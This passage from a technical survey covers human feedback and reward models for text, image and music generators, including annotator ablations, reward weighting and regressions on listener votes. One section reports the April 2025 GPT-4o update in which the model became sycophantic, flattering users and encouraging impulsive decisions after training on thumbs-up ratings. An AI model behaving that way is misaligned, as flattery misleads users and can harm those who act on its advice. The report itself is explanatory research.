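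In the planted experiment, the method removed between 81% and 95% of the shift DPO caused. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 usable judgements by 227 real raters. DPO made the model's answers longer, and their method removed about half the increase. Whether it should have removed more depends on why the raters chose longer answers. Some may have liked length for its own sake, while others may have wanted the extra information.

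### The same raters with better information

Feedback can change even when the raters stay the same. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a family of reward models for text. They ran an ablation on the information given to their annotators, removing one input and measuring what was lost.

The same annotators labelled three sets of response pairs, each under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw notes written by a language model, which described the type of task, what a user would want from a good answer and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but make the final judgement themselves.

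| Training data for the reward model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| With labels based on the responses alone | 71.4 |
| With labels that also used the written notes | 72.1 |
| With labels from the full procedure | 74.2 |

Using different pairs for each condition kept annotators from remembering their earlier answers, but one set of pairs might have been better to begin with. To check, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on each set before relabelling, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore easily explain the 0.4-point gain from the basic labels, but it is much less likely to explain the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure.

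Several of the benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Annotators can use a search engine to check a fact, but not to decide which of two songs is more enjoyable. So the result is good evidence that informed raters produce more accurate rewards for factual tasks, but it is little evidence about matters of taste. A language model also had some influence on the human labels through the notes, because it had suggested what each annotator should look for.

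Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tried replacing human annotators with language models. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Guiding the language models with similar examples that people had labelled added another 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the language models they used may have been poor judges, and newer ones might do better.

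### User feedback in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout of the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to existing rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

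Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on the users' reward, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the users' reward counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The developer's choice of weight changes which answer wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

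OpenAI's tests before the release also relied partly on users. A small number tried the update, and their feedback and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in a test, so such a test is poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy at that stage.

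The people who liked an answer may also have come to dislike the model later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People give a thumbs-up just after reading an answer, so it can't record whether they regretted following the advice a month later.

A developer can add users' feedback, see good results in tests with users and still release a model that it soon has to withdraw, as OpenAI did. We can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI said each change may have contributed. Paid raters might not have avoided the problem either, since they may like flattery too. To measure the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have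 to train the same update without it and compare the two versions.

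## Separate ratings for following the prompt and for quality

A person casting a single vote weighs prompt adherence against quality, much as OpenAI weighed several rewards in its GPT-4o update, but the vote doesn't record the weights. Researchers can instead ask people to rate each criterion separately and choose the weights themselves.

### One score or several

The simplest way to recombine separate scores is a weighted sum:

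reward = w · adherence + (1 − w) · quality

For the earlier prompt, "a red bicycle against a blue door", raters might give the beautiful harbour with no bicycle 2 out of 10 for prompt adherence and 9 for quality, and the flat, slightly blurred picture of the bicycle 8 for adherence and 5 for quality.

| Weight on adherence | Harbour | Bicycle | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 | Harbour |
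| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | Bicycle |

Every row uses the same images and ratings. When raters give one overall score, their own priorities determine how much following the prompt counts relative to quality, and that weight can't be determined from their votes. If they score the two separately, the developer chooses the weight and can change it later without collecting new ratings.

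Equal weights can favor one score over another, because the scores may come in different units. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned music generators on three automatic scores, for prompt adherence, audio quality and musical consistency. In one of their examples, adherence is 0.26 and audio quality is 8.24. If those numbers were simply added, adherence would contribute very little to the total.

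They generated 16 clips for each prompt and kept a pair for training only if one clip beat the other on all three criteria. The winner's lead had to be in the top 5% of differences on one criterion and above the median on the other two. This rule would exclude the harbour and the bicycle, since each wins on one criterion. It avoids adding the scores, so it needs no weights, but a generator trained this way gets no examples of what to do when the criteria conflict.

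Another option is to multiply the scores, which gives the harbour 18 and the bicycle 40, because a very low score on one criterion greatly lowers the product.

Developers can also learn the weights from people's choices. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a language model that can process images writes rules that might explain why people preferred one picture to another. The model then scores each picture on each rule, using its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture satisfies the rule. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict 256 human choices and drops rules that add little. Anyone can inspect the weights, but they reflect the priorities of whoever made those 256 choices.

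A single overall label can also train a generator toward the worse result on one criterion. If raters prefer the bicycle picture overall, DPO makes that picture more likely, including its flat lighting. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, address this by giving the generator an extra input during training that shows which criteria each image won, lost or tied. Users can then request an image that wins on all of them. They report that their method, trained only on pairs with conflicting criteria, did better than ordinary DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs.

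An overall label does more harm when the criteria conflict more often. In CMI-Pref, the music dataset from Ma and colleagues, annotators chose different clips for musicality and prompt adherence in 718 of 4,027 comparisons, or 18%. In the other 82%, a single vote would have matched both choices.

### What listeners report on separate scales

Ouyang and colleagues recorded failures to follow instructions separately from overall quality, but the clearest comparison of several scales comes from music. Ziv and colleagues hired annotators to compare clips for 100 prompts, with five annotators per pair. Each annotator said which clip they preferred overall, which sounded cleaner and more professional, which fitted the prompt better, and which had more "musicality", meaning it was more pleasing, interesting and creative.

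The table gives net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The 95% margins of error range from about 6 to 12 points.

| Comparison | Overall | Audio quality | Prompt adherence | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tuned model against its untuned version | +25 | +12 | +24 | +20 |
| Smaller tuned model against MusicGen | +2 | +17 | −3 | +3 |
| Smaller tuned model against MelodyFlow | +37 | +57 | +15 | +33 |
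| Smaller tuned model against AudioLDM 2 | +41 | +71 | +13 | +38 |
| Larger tuned model against its untuned version, MelodyFlow | +17 | +43 | +2 | +17 |

An overall vote alone would not have shown many of these differences. Listeners had no clear overall preference between the smaller tuned model and MusicGen, but they thought the tuned model sounded cleaner. Tuning the larger model greatly improved its audio quality but produced no detectable gain in adherence. Overall preference stayed within five points of musicality throughout, which is unsurprising because the musicality question was partly about which clip was more pleasing.

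However, Ziv and colleagues removed prompts that mentioned low-quality audio from the test, so the results don't show what the tuned models do when a user wants a recording to sound rough.

Ma and colleagues built a reward model, CMI-RM, that gives a music clip separate scores for musicality and adherence to the prompt. The prompt is a written description, with optional lyrics and an optional reference recording. The best version predicted held-out human choices with 78.2% accuracy on musicality and 74.0% on adherence, close to the 75% rate at which a second annotation matched the first.

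The two scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully separated the criteria. But if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, this correlation means they would rank two random clips in the same order about 83% of the time. The annotators' two votes matched 82% of the time, so CMI-RM may simply have learned the overlap in its training data.

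### Whether people can keep the criteria apart

CMI-Pref includes clips from 23 generators, and a better generator probably makes better music and also follows prompts more closely. The two votes could therefore overlap even if annotators didn't confuse the questions.

The published agreement rates allow a stricter check. Suppose that an annotator's two answers were independent judgements, linked only by the clips. Let c be how often one person's two answers coincide, and let a₁ and a₂ be how often two people agree on musicality and on adherence. Then

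2c − 1 ≤ √((2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1))

In the training data, two annotators agreed 72.4% of the time on musicality and 69.1% on adherence. At those rates, one person's answers to the two questions should match at most 71% of the time. The test set's higher agreement rates raise that limit to 75%, but the answers actually match 82% of the time.

The link between the answers must therefore have come from the individual annotators, unless the comparisons with repeated votes were very different from the rest. Annotators who liked a clip may have been more generous about whether it fitted the prompt, although the protocol required them to judge the two separately. The same pattern could also appear if some annotators hurried and picked their favourite clip for both questions.

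People can still separate the criteria to some extent. Ziv and colleagues' annotators answered all four questions about the same clips, yet gave the larger tuned model a lead of 43 points on audio quality but only 2 on following the prompt.

Ma and colleagues had told annotators to judge musicality independently of the prompt, so they also looked for overlap by testing whether the prompt influenced musicality votes. They trained one version of CMI-RM with the prompt and one without it, then tested both on 125 pairs for each kind of prompt.

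| What the prompt contained | Musicality accuracy with the prompt | Without it | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, reference audio and lyrics | 82.4% | 68.8% | +13.6 |
| Text and reference audio | 79.2% | 68.8% | +10.4 |
| Text and lyrics | 72.0% | 76.0% | −4.0 |
| Text only | 68.8% | 67.2% | +1.6 |
| All 500 pairs | 75.6% | 70.2% | +5.4 |

The overall gain is 27 pairs. The prompts with reference audio account for a gain of 30, and the others for a net loss of three, which could easily be chance.

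Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that annotators can't fully ignore what the prompt asked for. Their example is a prompt for a "lo-fi aesthetic". Lo-fi music often has deliberate hiss or crackle, so an annotator who has read the prompt may hear a rough recording as a musical choice when it might otherwise sound like a fault.

If an annotator has read a prompt that asks for crackle, they seem right not to count the crackle as a defect, and a clean clip isn't obviously the better recording. Part of the overlap between adherence and quality ratings may therefore come from the criteria themselves, and rater training wouldn't remove that part.

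The other explanation is that the prompt helps the reward model regardless of how the annotators rated the clips. A generator made each clip from its prompt, so the prompt indicates what the clip was supposed to sound like. The reward model can use that to spot faults that are hard to detect from the audio alone.

The pattern in the table fits the model-based explanation slightly better. If words like "lo-fi" had changed annotators' standards, accuracy should have risen noticeably with text-only prompts, but it rose by only two pairs. A reference recording gives the model an example of finished music to compare with the clip. But annotators had to take in the whole prompt before judging, so a reference recording may have changed their standards more than a few words could. The text component of CMI-RM may also be too weak to pick up what "lo-fi" implies. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop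 in accuracy with lyrics to that component.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could ask one group to judge musicality with the prompts visible and another to judge the same clips with the prompts hidden. A difference between the groups' votes would mean that seeing the prompts affected the annotators' judgments. If the prompt still helped a model predict the votes of people who never saw it, the model would be using a shortcut.

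In Ziv and colleagues' listening test, annotators preferred the tuned model by 0.43 on lo-fi prompts, compared with 0.22 on all prompts, on a scale from −2 to 2. The margin of error for lo-fi is 0.38, but there is no sign that cleaner sound put listeners off. However, many lo-fi tracks are mellow beats that may not need audible hiss.

A reward learned from people's enjoyment can also overlap with audio quality. Ziv and colleagues replaced their musical consistency score with an automatic predictor of enjoyment, trained on human ratings. Predicted audio quality rose further than before, from 8.26 to 8.39 on a ten-point scale. But the tempo became less steady than in the untuned model, whereas the consistency score had made it steadier. This suggests that the enjoyment predictor mostly rewarded clean production, although a steady tempo isn't the same as good music.

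### Getting adherence back out of one score

A developer who has only an overall reward model could try to estimate prompt adherence by subtraction. TuneJury, the music reward model that Kim and colleagues trained on pooled datasets, can score a clip with or without its prompt. The score without the prompt should reflect only how good the clip sounds, so subtracting it from the score with the prompt should leave the part that depends on the prompt.

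Kim and colleagues subtracted TuneJury's score for a clip without the prompt from its score with the prompt, using clips that people had rated separately for musicality and adherence. The result did not recover the adherence ratings. One likely reason is that TuneJury was trained on pairs of clips. When both clips in a pair share a prompt, only the difference between their scores matters, so training does not keep scores for different prompts on the same level. The subtraction therefore leaves an arbitrary offset that can vary by prompt. Training also did not require the prompt's effect on the score to reflect adherence.

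A small new network trained directly on adherence ratings did better. Kim and colleagues used a straight-line fit to predict each clip's adherence rating from its musicality rating, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. If the predicted rating were 3.4 and the actual rating 4.0, the leftover would be 0.6. The network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with these leftovers on clips it had not seen.

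That is a moderate result from only about 900 labelled clips, and performance was still improving when the labels ran out. The labels may also have contained errors. Ma and colleagues excluded the adherence ratings of MusicEval, one of the two datasets involved, from their benchmark because some prompts and audio files didn't match. A few hundred direct ratings seem more useful than thousands of overall preferences for a developer who wants an adherence score.

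### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

Following a prompt that asks for blur, grain or bad lighting conflicts with conventional standards of image quality. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four effects that guidelines for image raters describe as bad. Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

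Guo and colleagues used a language model to pick which image in each pair better matched the rewritten prompt, and its choices agreed well with human judgements. They then checked whether reward models, given the rewritten prompt, also scored that image higher. The test included CLIP and BLIP, which were trained to match images with text and were the starting points for several of the reward models.

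| Model | Tuned on human preferences | Scored the matching image higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the image that didn't follow the prompt more than half the time. In one pair, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture, and HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that matched and 11.56 to the conventional one. MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) was designed to score images on several criteria, but it did worse than PickScore, which has a single score. Designing a model to use several criteria therefore doesn't guarantee that it will favor the image that follows the prompt when adherence and quality conflict.

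The high scores for CLIP and BLIP are weak evidence that these models understand prompts. The other published figures suggest that the image made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model that always chose the less attractive image would have scored very well. The test is more useful for detecting a bias towards polished images.

Guo and colleagues also tested real photographs. They collected 2,928 pictures with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional effects from a dataset of images posted on photography sites. For each one, they generated a clean image with the same subject. They then scored both images against a prompt describing the photograph, including its style. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for effects that imitate damaged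 film.

Some of that gap may reflect the difference between photographs and generated images, because HPSv3 also gives real paintings lower scores than the output of most recent generators. But all the originals were photographs, so this can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for damaged film than for other effects. Blurring clean photographs and scoring them before and after would show how much the effect itself changes the score.

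The bias extends to facial expressions. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. Only the negative faces had been edited, so editing flaws may have lowered their scores.

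These scores matter because developers use such reward models to tune generators. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux tuned partly on HPSv2.1. In about 64% of cases, its image for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its image for the original caption did. By contrast, tuning another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on PickScore made its images more conventionally attractive but did not significantly reduce how often they matched the rewritten prompt.

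Kao and colleagues show that the problem can also affect ordinary prompts. They tuned a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps and then asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still scored highly. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Detail that the prompt didn't mention

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that reward models built on CLIP care too much about matching the prompt and so mark down images with rich detail. They approximate the CLIP score as

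shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains 9 units, of which 3 are also in the prompt, and scores 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. A detailed image contains 16 units, of which 3.2 are also in the prompt, and scores 3.2/√(4 × 16), or 0.4, although it matches the prompt slightly better. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares learned representations and doesn't measure information.

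To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, one chosen by a user and the other rejected. They added a third image to each pair, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a longer, more detailed version of the prompt. They also trained models to produce two scores. The ICT score measures how fully an image contains what the prompt describes, and its training is meant to keep it from penalizing extra detail. The HP score is based on the image alone. Multiplying the two scores gives ICT-HP.

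| Model | Scored the user's choice above the rejected image | Scored the detailed image above the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% |

These results don't support the claim in its strong form. PickScore, which is built on CLIP, gave the detailed image the higher score three times out of four. Ba and colleagues labelled the detailed image the best of the three by construction, without a human vote. Their models learned from those labels and could reach 100% accuracy just by recognising the newer generator's style. On the pairs that people judged, ICT-HP was about eight points less accurate than PickScore.

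A comparison using one generator modestly supports the claim. Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from both the short and the detailed prompts. The images from the detailed prompts scored slightly lower on CLIP and ImageReward, and the average PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01.

Guo and colleagues want reward models to give the prompt more weight when it conflicts with polish, while Ba and colleagues want a close match to count for less once an image covers the prompt. Both could be right about different requests. The prompt "a cat" leaves nearly everything open, so an image with a detailed background still follows it, but "a blurred, grainy cat" specifies how polished the image should look.

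### The case for polish

The main defence of these reward models is that most people want attractive pictures. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, and they don't regard the models' behaviour as a technical failure. Ba and colleagues' user study supports this defence. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, considering both visual appeal and how well the image expressed the prompt. They preferred images from a generator tuned on the HP score, which is computed without the prompt, to the original generator's images 70.9% of the time.

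Penalising every blurred image could also be sensible. If one prompt in 100 asks for blur and ten images in 100 are blurred by accident, the penalty will be right about ten times as often as it is wrong.

This argument is good for prompts that don't specify a style, but much weaker when a user has explicitly asked for blur, because giving that user a blurred picture doesn't affect anyone else's pictures. Guo and colleagues point to Google's Nano Banana as evidence that one generator can make attractive images for ordinary prompts and unattractive ones on request. In their published scores, its images for ordinary captions averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3, close to the 12.2 of Flux before the HPSv2.1 tuning. When the prompt asked for unattractive effects, Nano Banana's score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.2 for that version of Flux and 1.1 for DanceFlux. Nano Banana is a closed model, so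 this doesn't show which kind of training made the difference.

HPSv3 is also poor evidence of what most users want. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of its annotators were aged 18 to 40, and all had to match professional artists' judgements 80% of the time to qualify. Its developers then trained it only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Someone who likes grainy photographs might have failed the test, and if they had passed, their disagreement with other annotators about a pair would probably have kept it out of the training data.

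## Ablations and regressions: which attributes raters reward

When people have cast only one vote on each pair, researchers have to infer what the voters were responding to. One way is to ablate the reward model's inputs, for example by removing the prompt or most of the audio. Another is to fit a regression that finds which weights on several attribute scores best reproduce the votes. Both methods identify what helps a model predict choices, which may differ from what influenced the people who made them.

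### What MusicLM's users responded to

Cideron and colleagues examined whether users of Google's MusicLM site were paying attention to prompt adherence, sound quality or musicality when they gave a clip a trophy. They had automatic scores for only the first two, so they treated whatever those scores left unexplained as musicality.

| Method of predicting the user's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward model | 60% |
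| Reward model trained without the prompt | About 60% |
| Reward model trained on 3 to 5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| Pick the clip with the higher sound-quality score | 53.3% |
| Pick the clip with the higher MuLan score for prompt adherence | 51.6% |

With about 15,000 held-out choices, the sampling error is less than one point, so both automatic scores did slightly better than guessing. Cideron and colleagues conclude that adherence was not a main driver of users' choices, that quality predicted them somewhat better, and that other elements of the music also mattered.

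The conclusion about adherence is weaker than it looks, partly because one generator made both clips from the same prompt. Suppose users always reject a clip that clearly ignores the prompt, but only 5% of pairs contain one such clip, and in the other 95% both clips fit the prompt equally well. A perfect adherence score would then predict only 52.5% of choices (5% plus half of 95%).

The MuLan score is also a problematic measure for MusicLM, because MusicLM uses MuLan to encode the prompt. If MuLan's embedding of "a slow waltz" doesn't capture the word "slow", MusicLM never receives that instruction, and the MuLan score can't penalise a fast waltz, even though a user would notice the mistake.

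The effect of an inaccurate score is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of votes that go to the clip that really fits the prompt better, and m the share of pairs on which the score identifies that clip. If the score's mistakes are unrelated to the votes, the score matches the votes with probability qm + (1 − q)(1 − m), which rearranges to

2 × match − 1 = (2q − 1)(2m − 1)

The table applies this formula to both of the automatic scores.

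| If the score finds the better clip | Votes for the clip that fits better | Votes for the clip that sounds cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| 70% of the time | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 60% of the time | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| 55% of the time | 66.0% | 83.0% |

Nobody has measured MuLan's accuracy on MusicLM's pairs. A rough guide comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested MuQ-MuLan, a later model of the same kind, on 250 pairs whose prompts had no reference audio. In 66.4% of pairs, it picked the clip that annotators thought fitted the prompt better. Those clips came from many generators, and two clips from one generator are probably harder to tell apart. The third and fourth rows are therefore quite plausible, and in them both attributes matter a good deal more than the raw percentages suggest.

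### What cropping removes

The main evidence that users cared about more than sound quality comes from a test with cropped clips. Cideron and colleagues reason that quality stays fairly constant through a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. If users had cared only about quality, a reward model given three to five seconds should have been about as accurate as one given the whole clip. Accuracy fell from 60% to 56% with the cropped clips, so the researchers infer that other musical elements also mattered to users.

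That inference is reasonable, but a short excerpt also contains less evidence about quality. It may miss a crackle that starts at the twelfth second, and a longer recording gives a steadier estimate even when the sound hardly changes. The excerpt may also leave out the trumpet that the prompt asked for. Cropping therefore removes evidence about all three attributes, and the four-point drop could come from any of them.

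With only the excerpts, the model also beat guessing by six points, compared with ten for the full model. Much of its predictive accuracy apparently came from what can be heard in a few seconds, which is long enough to notice an unpleasant voice or a popular style but not a song's structure. A better test would cut the whole clip into short pieces and shuffle them before training, which would remove the order of events but keep nearly all the evidence about sound quality.

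Kim and colleagues ran a related check on TuneJury, their reward model for music, by playing eight recordings backwards. The average score fell from −0.10 to −0.74. Adding white noise at a tenth of the music's amplitude lowered it almost as much, to −0.72. Reversal leaves the overall mix of frequencies unchanged, so TuneJury must respond to how the sound develops over time. However, reversed notes swell and then stop abruptly, so TuneJury may have been reacting more to these strange sounds than to the reversed melody.

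Clip length also affected the score. Cutting the same recordings from ten seconds to three lowered the average from −0.10 to −0.65. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means a typical listener would prefer the ten-second version to the three-second one 63% of the time. Scores for clips of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, which matters if a developer uses them to choose training data.

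### What removing the prompt can tell us

MusicLM's reward model performed as well without the prompt as with it, which is the other evidence against adherence. Adherence can't be assessed without the prompt, so if the full model had been using adherence, removing the prompt should have made it perform worse.

But the full model may have failed to learn how to compare text with sound. It trained for 10,000 steps on 32 pairs at a time, so it saw each of its 285,000 training pairs about once. General preferences, such as a preference for clean recordings, apply to every pair and are easy to learn from that much data. Judging whether a clip sounds like "a wistful, nostalgic indie folk-pop song" is harder to learn, because each prompt needs its own comparison.

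TuneJury's ablation gives some support to this explanation. Kim and colleagues trained seven versions on different combinations of three inputs: the prompt, an audio summary from CLAP (a model trained to match sound with text), and an audio summary from MERT (a model trained on music alone). They tested each version on 2,035 pairs, 1,560 of them from AIME, the dataset that Grötschla and colleagues collected through Prolific.

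| Input to the reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on AIME pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| CLAP audio | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| CLAP audio and prompt | 70.8% | 67.1% |
| MERT audio | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| MERT audio and prompt | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Both kinds of audio | 70.1% | 67.1% |
| Both kinds of audio and prompt | 70.5% | 67.4% |

Kim and colleagues take the first row as confirmation that the signal comes mainly from the audio. The row is weak evidence for this, because a model that sees only the prompt cannot choose between two clips made from the same prompt. SongEval, another of the four datasets in the test, has no prompts, so every clip gets the same blank input and must get the same score. The prompt-only version's reported accuracy of 51.8% there can reflect only how the test counts ties.

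In versions with the same audio, adding the prompt raised overall accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points each time. Kim and colleagues trained each version once and estimate that a repeat could move the result by about a point, so this is not a detectable gain.

The AIME column is more surprising. About half of the AIME test pairs should be votes on which clip fitted its tags better, not on which one people preferred. A model that could judge adherence ought to have been more accurate on those pairs when it saw the tags. Adding the tags changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.3 points.

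TuneJury may be unable to measure how well a clip fits its tags. If so, the same weakness could explain why MusicLM's reward model gained nothing from prompts, and the ablation would be weak evidence of what users wanted. Or the participants may have picked the clip they liked better even when asked about tags. Scoring the two halves of AIME separately, with and without the tags, would at least show whether the prompt helps on the questions where it should.

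Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in another test, on 500 clips with separate human ratings. TuneJury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with musicality but only 0.25 with prompt adherence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that single votes can't show whether raters cared more about musicality or whether musicality is just easier for a model to detect.

One result hints that prompts matter more to the people who write them. Kim and colleagues blanked out the prompts when testing the trained TuneJury. On their own test pairs, this changed the predicted winner in only 169 cases, of which the model was right in 89 with the prompt and 80 without it. On 1,340 votes from Music Arena, where users judge clips for their own prompts, accuracy was 71.9% with the prompt and 70.1% without it, a difference of only 25 votes. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between Music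 Arena's prompts and some of TuneJury's training data, which is at least as good an explanation as the users' interest in their own requests.

### The Music Arena regression

Music Arena's votes are better suited than MusicLM's to studying adherence, because the two clips in a pair usually come from different generators and can differ more in how well they fit the prompt. Ma and colleagues used their reward model, CMI-RM, to score both clips in each of the 1,340 pairs separately for musicality and adherence, then tested how well the score differences predicted users' votes.

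| Predictor | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Musicality score alone | 73.4% |
| Adherence score alone | 69.7% |
| The two scores added together | 72.6% |
| Logistic regression on both scores | 73.1% |

The fitted regression was

P(A preferred to B) = σ(0.06 + 1.23 · musicality lead + 0.20 · adherence lead)

where a lead is A's score minus B's. If A leads by one unit on musicality and the clips tie on adherence, the formula gives A a 78% chance of winning. With the leads the other way round, A's chance is 56%. Ma and colleagues conclude that musicality has an overwhelmingly dominant influence on what users prefer.

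The weights alone can't support such a strong conclusion, because the two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.85, as the previous section described. When two predictors are this closely correlated, a regression has to estimate their separate weights from the minority of cases in which they differ, so small changes in the data can change the weights a lot.

Ordinary linear regression shows the problem most simply. If both predictors have the same spread, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and ρ is their correlation with each other, the weights are

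w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²) and w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

The table shows what happens when ρ is 0.85 and musicality has a correlation of 0.50 with the votes.

| Correlation of adherence with the votes | Weight on musicality | Weight on adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

In the last row, adherence alone is nearly as good a predictor as musicality, but its weight is almost zero. A low weight therefore means that a score adds little once the regression includes the other one, and the attribute may still be related to people's choices.

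The published accuracies also give an estimate of how strongly users favoured musicality. The musicality and adherence scores predict the same preference on most pairs, so the 3.7-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from the pairs on which they conflict. If they conflict on 17% of pairs, as a correlation of 0.85 would suggest, users must have agreed with the musicality score on about 61% of those pairs. That share would be 69% if the scores conflicted on 10% of pairs, and 57% if they conflicted on 25%.

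On this estimate, musicality still matters more, but the 61–39 split is modest. It is also uncertain because it is based on only about 230 pairs, or 17% of the votes. The raw votes on those pairs would be more informative than the regression weights.

A regression can also underestimate the weight of an attribute that is scored inaccurately. CMI-RM predicts annotators' votes on musicality somewhat better than their votes on adherence. But the gap seems to disappear on prompts without reference audio, which are closer to those on Music Arena. Accuracy on these prompts was about 70% for both attributes, although the two figures come from different versions of the model. Measurement error is therefore probably not the main reason for the low weight on adherence.

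The 69.7% for adherence alone, by contrast, may overstate how much adherence influences votes. Better generators tend to do well on both attributes, so an adherence score can predict votes by indicating which generator is better, even if users never think about the prompt. Analysing only pairs from generators of similar overall strength would reduce this problem.

Music Arena users probably give musicality more weight than adherence. In Ziv and colleagues' listening test, participants rated each attribute themselves, and their overall preferences also followed musicality closely.

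### Quality matters more when it varies

Sound quality predicts listeners' choices much better in Music Arena than in the MusicLM data. Ma and colleagues tested a model from Audiobox Aesthetics, a set of automatic audio ratings, that predicts production quality without seeing the prompt. Picking the clip with the higher predicted quality matched 67.5% of Music Arena votes. The equivalent test on MusicLM's users gave 53.3%.

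The two studies used different quality models and different users, so taste could explain some of that difference. The choice of clips is a more obvious cause, because an attribute can influence a vote only if the clips differ on it. Two clips from MusicLM share most of their technical flaws, while a recent commercial generator and an older open one may differ in ways that anyone can hear.

The same point may explain why the production-quality model matched 74.9% of Music Arena votes in September 2025 but only 63.3% in December. Ma and colleagues suggest that both the generators and users' preferences were changing. If newer generators rarely produce audible defects, fewer pairs will differ noticeably in production quality, and users will have to choose on other grounds. However, the decline wasn't steady, since the model matched 68.0% of votes in July and August, and the monthly samples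 are small.

Production quality doesn't seem to fully explain people's strongest preferences. In CMI-Pref, Ma and colleagues' own dataset, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one clip to the other. On the 306 test pairs with strong preferences about musicality, the production-quality model picked the preferred clip 71.9% of the time and CMI-RM 81.7%. CMI-RM was trained on votes from the same annotation project, which gave it an advantage, but the ten-point gap may also reflect musical qualities that a measure of clean production misses.

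Ma and colleagues also tested one specific kind of adherence, whether the singer delivers the words in the prompt. They transcribed the vocals automatically and picked the clip with fewer errors. This matched annotators' choices in 60.0% of 225 comparisons, while CMI-RM reached 76.0% on prompts with lyrics. Getting the words right evidently helps, but annotators also considered, for example, how natural the voice sounded and how well the lyrics suited the music.

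### Image attributes rated one by one

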